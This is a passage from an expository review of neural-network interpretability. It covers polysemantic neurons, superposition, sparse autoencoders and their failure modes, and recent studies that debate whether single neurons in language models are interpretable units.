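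Researchers often test whether a network represents a feature by training a linear probe, a linear decoder for that feature alone. In this example, a probe would explain only half of the feature's variance, even though the network can recover the feature almost perfectly. A mediocre probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

### Three sources of a mixed neuron

Lecomte and colleagues found single neurons with opposite weights for two features even in networks with plenty of neurons, where the sharing was an accident of the starting weights. You therefore can't tell from one such neuron whether the network was short of space. The table lists what else to look for.

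| | Rotation | Chance collision | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable features | No more than neurons | No more than neurons | More than neurons |
| Angles between feature directions | 90° | 180° for two features that share a neuron, otherwise 90° | Some overlap is unavoidable |
| Effect of more neurons | Neurons stay mixed | Shared neurons become rarer, in proportion to 1/m | The need to overlap disappears once there is a neuron for every feature |
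| Suitable tool | A change of axes | Separate labels for positive and negative activity, or splitting the neuron | A sparse autoencoder |

Rotation is the easiest case. Principal component analysis, a standard tool for finding new axes, picks the directions in which activity varies most. It fails for the rotated pair (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 if a and b vary equally, because activity then varies equally in every direction. Independent component analysis looks for the directions in which activity is least Gaussian. Sums of independent variables are closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so this method can recover a and b if they are not Gaussian. Neither method can return more directions than there are neurons.

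In Fanthomme and Monasson's integration networks, the currents of 1,000 neurons are combinations of two running totals. The decoders are already known, so the researcher doesn't need to search for them. Labelling each neuron separately would give about 1,000 different descriptions of the same two numbers.

The concept of a neuron only makes sense where something distinguishes the axes from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such axes a **privileged basis**. An activation function creates one because it acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream, the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and write to, has no activation function, so its individual coordinates probably mix features, though an optimiser such as Adam may align some features with them.

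The angles between feature directions distinguish rotation from the other two sources of mixing, but distinguishing a chance collision from superposition requires a count of the recoverable features. The count has to use the same type of decoder for every feature and a fixed limit on errors, since a ReLU decoder can recover two usable features from the code h = f₁ − f₂ and a strict linear decoder can recover none.

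The features in a trained language model are hard to count because nobody has a list of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews 2023 experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues searched for single neurons that detect a named property. In early layers, neurons that responded to a compound word also responded to unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three neurons separated one such compound almost perfectly from other word combinations. Superposition would produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the layer held more features than neurons. The neurons could instead have been detecting combinations of simpler features.

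Widening a language model is also an ambiguous test of whether its neurons are mixed for lack of room. A larger model usually learns more features, so its neurons may stay mixed even if it has enough room for every feature the smaller model learned.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber neurons, a decomposition needs more directions than the activity has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such a set from recorded activity h, without any labels:

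z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

There are many more units z than neurons. Training adjusts the weights U, the directions d_i, and the offsets b and c so that ĥ is close to h, with a penalty that keeps most units at zero. The aim is for each d_i to match the direction of one feature. For the code h = f₁ − f₂, two units are enough: max(h, 0) with direction 1 and max(−h, 0) with direction −1. This gives the same result as the ReLU decoder.

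The autoencoder's single linear step limits what it can recover. To recover every combination of up to k active features, one linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k², while a method that searches separately for the sparsest explanation of each input needs a number nearly proportional to k. Supporters of sparse autoencoders argue that the network itself probably can't use a feature that takes such a search to find. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the researchers who made this argument did not test it.

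Sparse autoencoders also fail in several well-known ways. They can split one feature across several units. A unit for a specific feature can absorb part of a more general feature, so the general feature's unit stays inactive on inputs where you would expect it to be active. Two autoencoders trained on the same activity from different starting weights can learn different units. In one experiment the survey describes, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

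In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a more general version of this problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders, probes and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Even convincing labels therefore need a comparison with an untrained network, particularly since random wiring is enough to make neurons selective.

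Sparsity can itself cause mixing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* proves that in an idealised autoencoder where each unit stands for one concept, the average number of active units plus the average squared error equals the average number of concepts present. If inputs contain three concepts on average and the autoencoder activates two units on average, its average squared error is 1. A unit that stands for a frequent pair of concepts can make this sum smaller, because it represents two concepts but counts as one active unit.

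Under any good measure of polysemanticity, purer units should therefore come with more active units or a larger error. The paper tested popular measures on autoencoders trained on two language models, Gemma and GPT-2, and none clearly showed this tradeoff. One of the most compute-intensive measures, in which a language model writes and scores a description of each unit, did worse than much simpler ones.

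### Shared words and missing concepts

One confound in measuring polysemantic neurons is that a neuron active for both money banks and river banks may be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, separated word from meaning by comparing pairs of sentences in which the target words were the same or different and had the same or different meanings. They tested 407 words on nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

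In all nine models, two sentences that shared a word but not its meaning activated more similar sets of neurons than two that shared a meaning but not a word. In the largest model, the similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference in similarity between the most similar pairs, which shared both word and meaning, and the least similar, which shared neither. The ratio was 0.45 in the largest model. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late layers, as you would expect if the network works out the meaning gradually.

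They then applied standard polysemanticity scores to the same sentences. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word. This figure comes only from words with several meanings, so it doesn't imply that 57% of polysemanticity is an illusion. When they corrected the score for neurons that detect particular words, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2 lost the label. The average over all layers was 10.4%. The correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, so the true share may be higher. It also works only on sentences with labelled meanings.

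Sparse autoencoders did not eliminate mixing. Between 18% and 36% of the units active for words with two meanings responded about equally to both, and quadrupling the number of units hardly changed the share. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is less convincing. One unit responded alike to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. These words have no form in common, so the unit can't be a word detector. The example is better evidence against the unit's published label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

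A neuron that responds to the word "bank" is pure if the task variable is the word and mixed if the variable is the word's meaning. A researcher may also not know the right variable. A comment on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical neuron that becomes more active when a system is warmer and also when two separate gases mix. A researcher who had never heard of entropy would call this neuron polysemantic, even though it tracks only entropy.

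### What a single neuron can still tell you

The usual view since about 2020 has been that single neurons are a misleading unit of analysis. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, began with results that support this view. For each class in a dataset, they listed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activity. The lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Removing the neurons that mattered most for one concept also hurt the model's performance on others. However, their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state passed between layers, where there is little reason to expect pure neurons.

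They also found that the same neuron tends to be active at different levels for different concepts. For the most important neurons, each concept's activity levels formed a bell-shaped curve that overlapped little with the others. They therefore edited a neuron only when its activity was within a set number of standard deviations of a concept's average. Compared with removing the whole neuron, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in a Llama model. The ranges are useful for editing a network, but it is less clear whether the network uses them, because a linear readout of one neuron can't single out a middle range of activity.

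The strongest recent defence of neurons as units for interpreting a network is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. The most important was InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If that is right, a shortage of neurons can't have made the original layer hard to interpret, because the number of neurons did not change.

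Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those in larger networks covered particular kinds of car. Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to related inputs. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Both this account and superposition predict purer neurons in wider networks. They differ on whether the features that share a neuron are related, so the best way to test between them is to follow a neuron through training, as Cammarata did.

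Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Neuron activity in this model can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. Counting poles is sensible for labelling, but it hides one kind of mixing. For example, a neuron in Lecomte and colleagues' autoencoder with weights of 1 and −1 for two unrelated features would count as two clean poles.

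The measurements behind this view come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (piece of text) to only a few of its groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these groups' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, so even a vague label like "sport" would pick out the passages for a football neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and they found that descriptions are most reliable when a neuron is strongly active.

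inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. This is a useful correction to the idea that a few neurons explain each prediction. It says little about whether those neurons are pure, since a larger model with finer concepts would also use more of them. A second finding bears on purity more directly. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens into groups, though inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

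Much of the disagreement comes from judging a neuron by its inputs alone. In a transformer, each neuron in the layers between attention steps adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what these vectors contribute. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

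*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on two practical tasks, detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour. Neurons chosen by their descriptions, with no further training, generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. A mixed neuron can still work for detection if it responds strongly enough to the right inputs, and for steering if it adds the right thing to the output.
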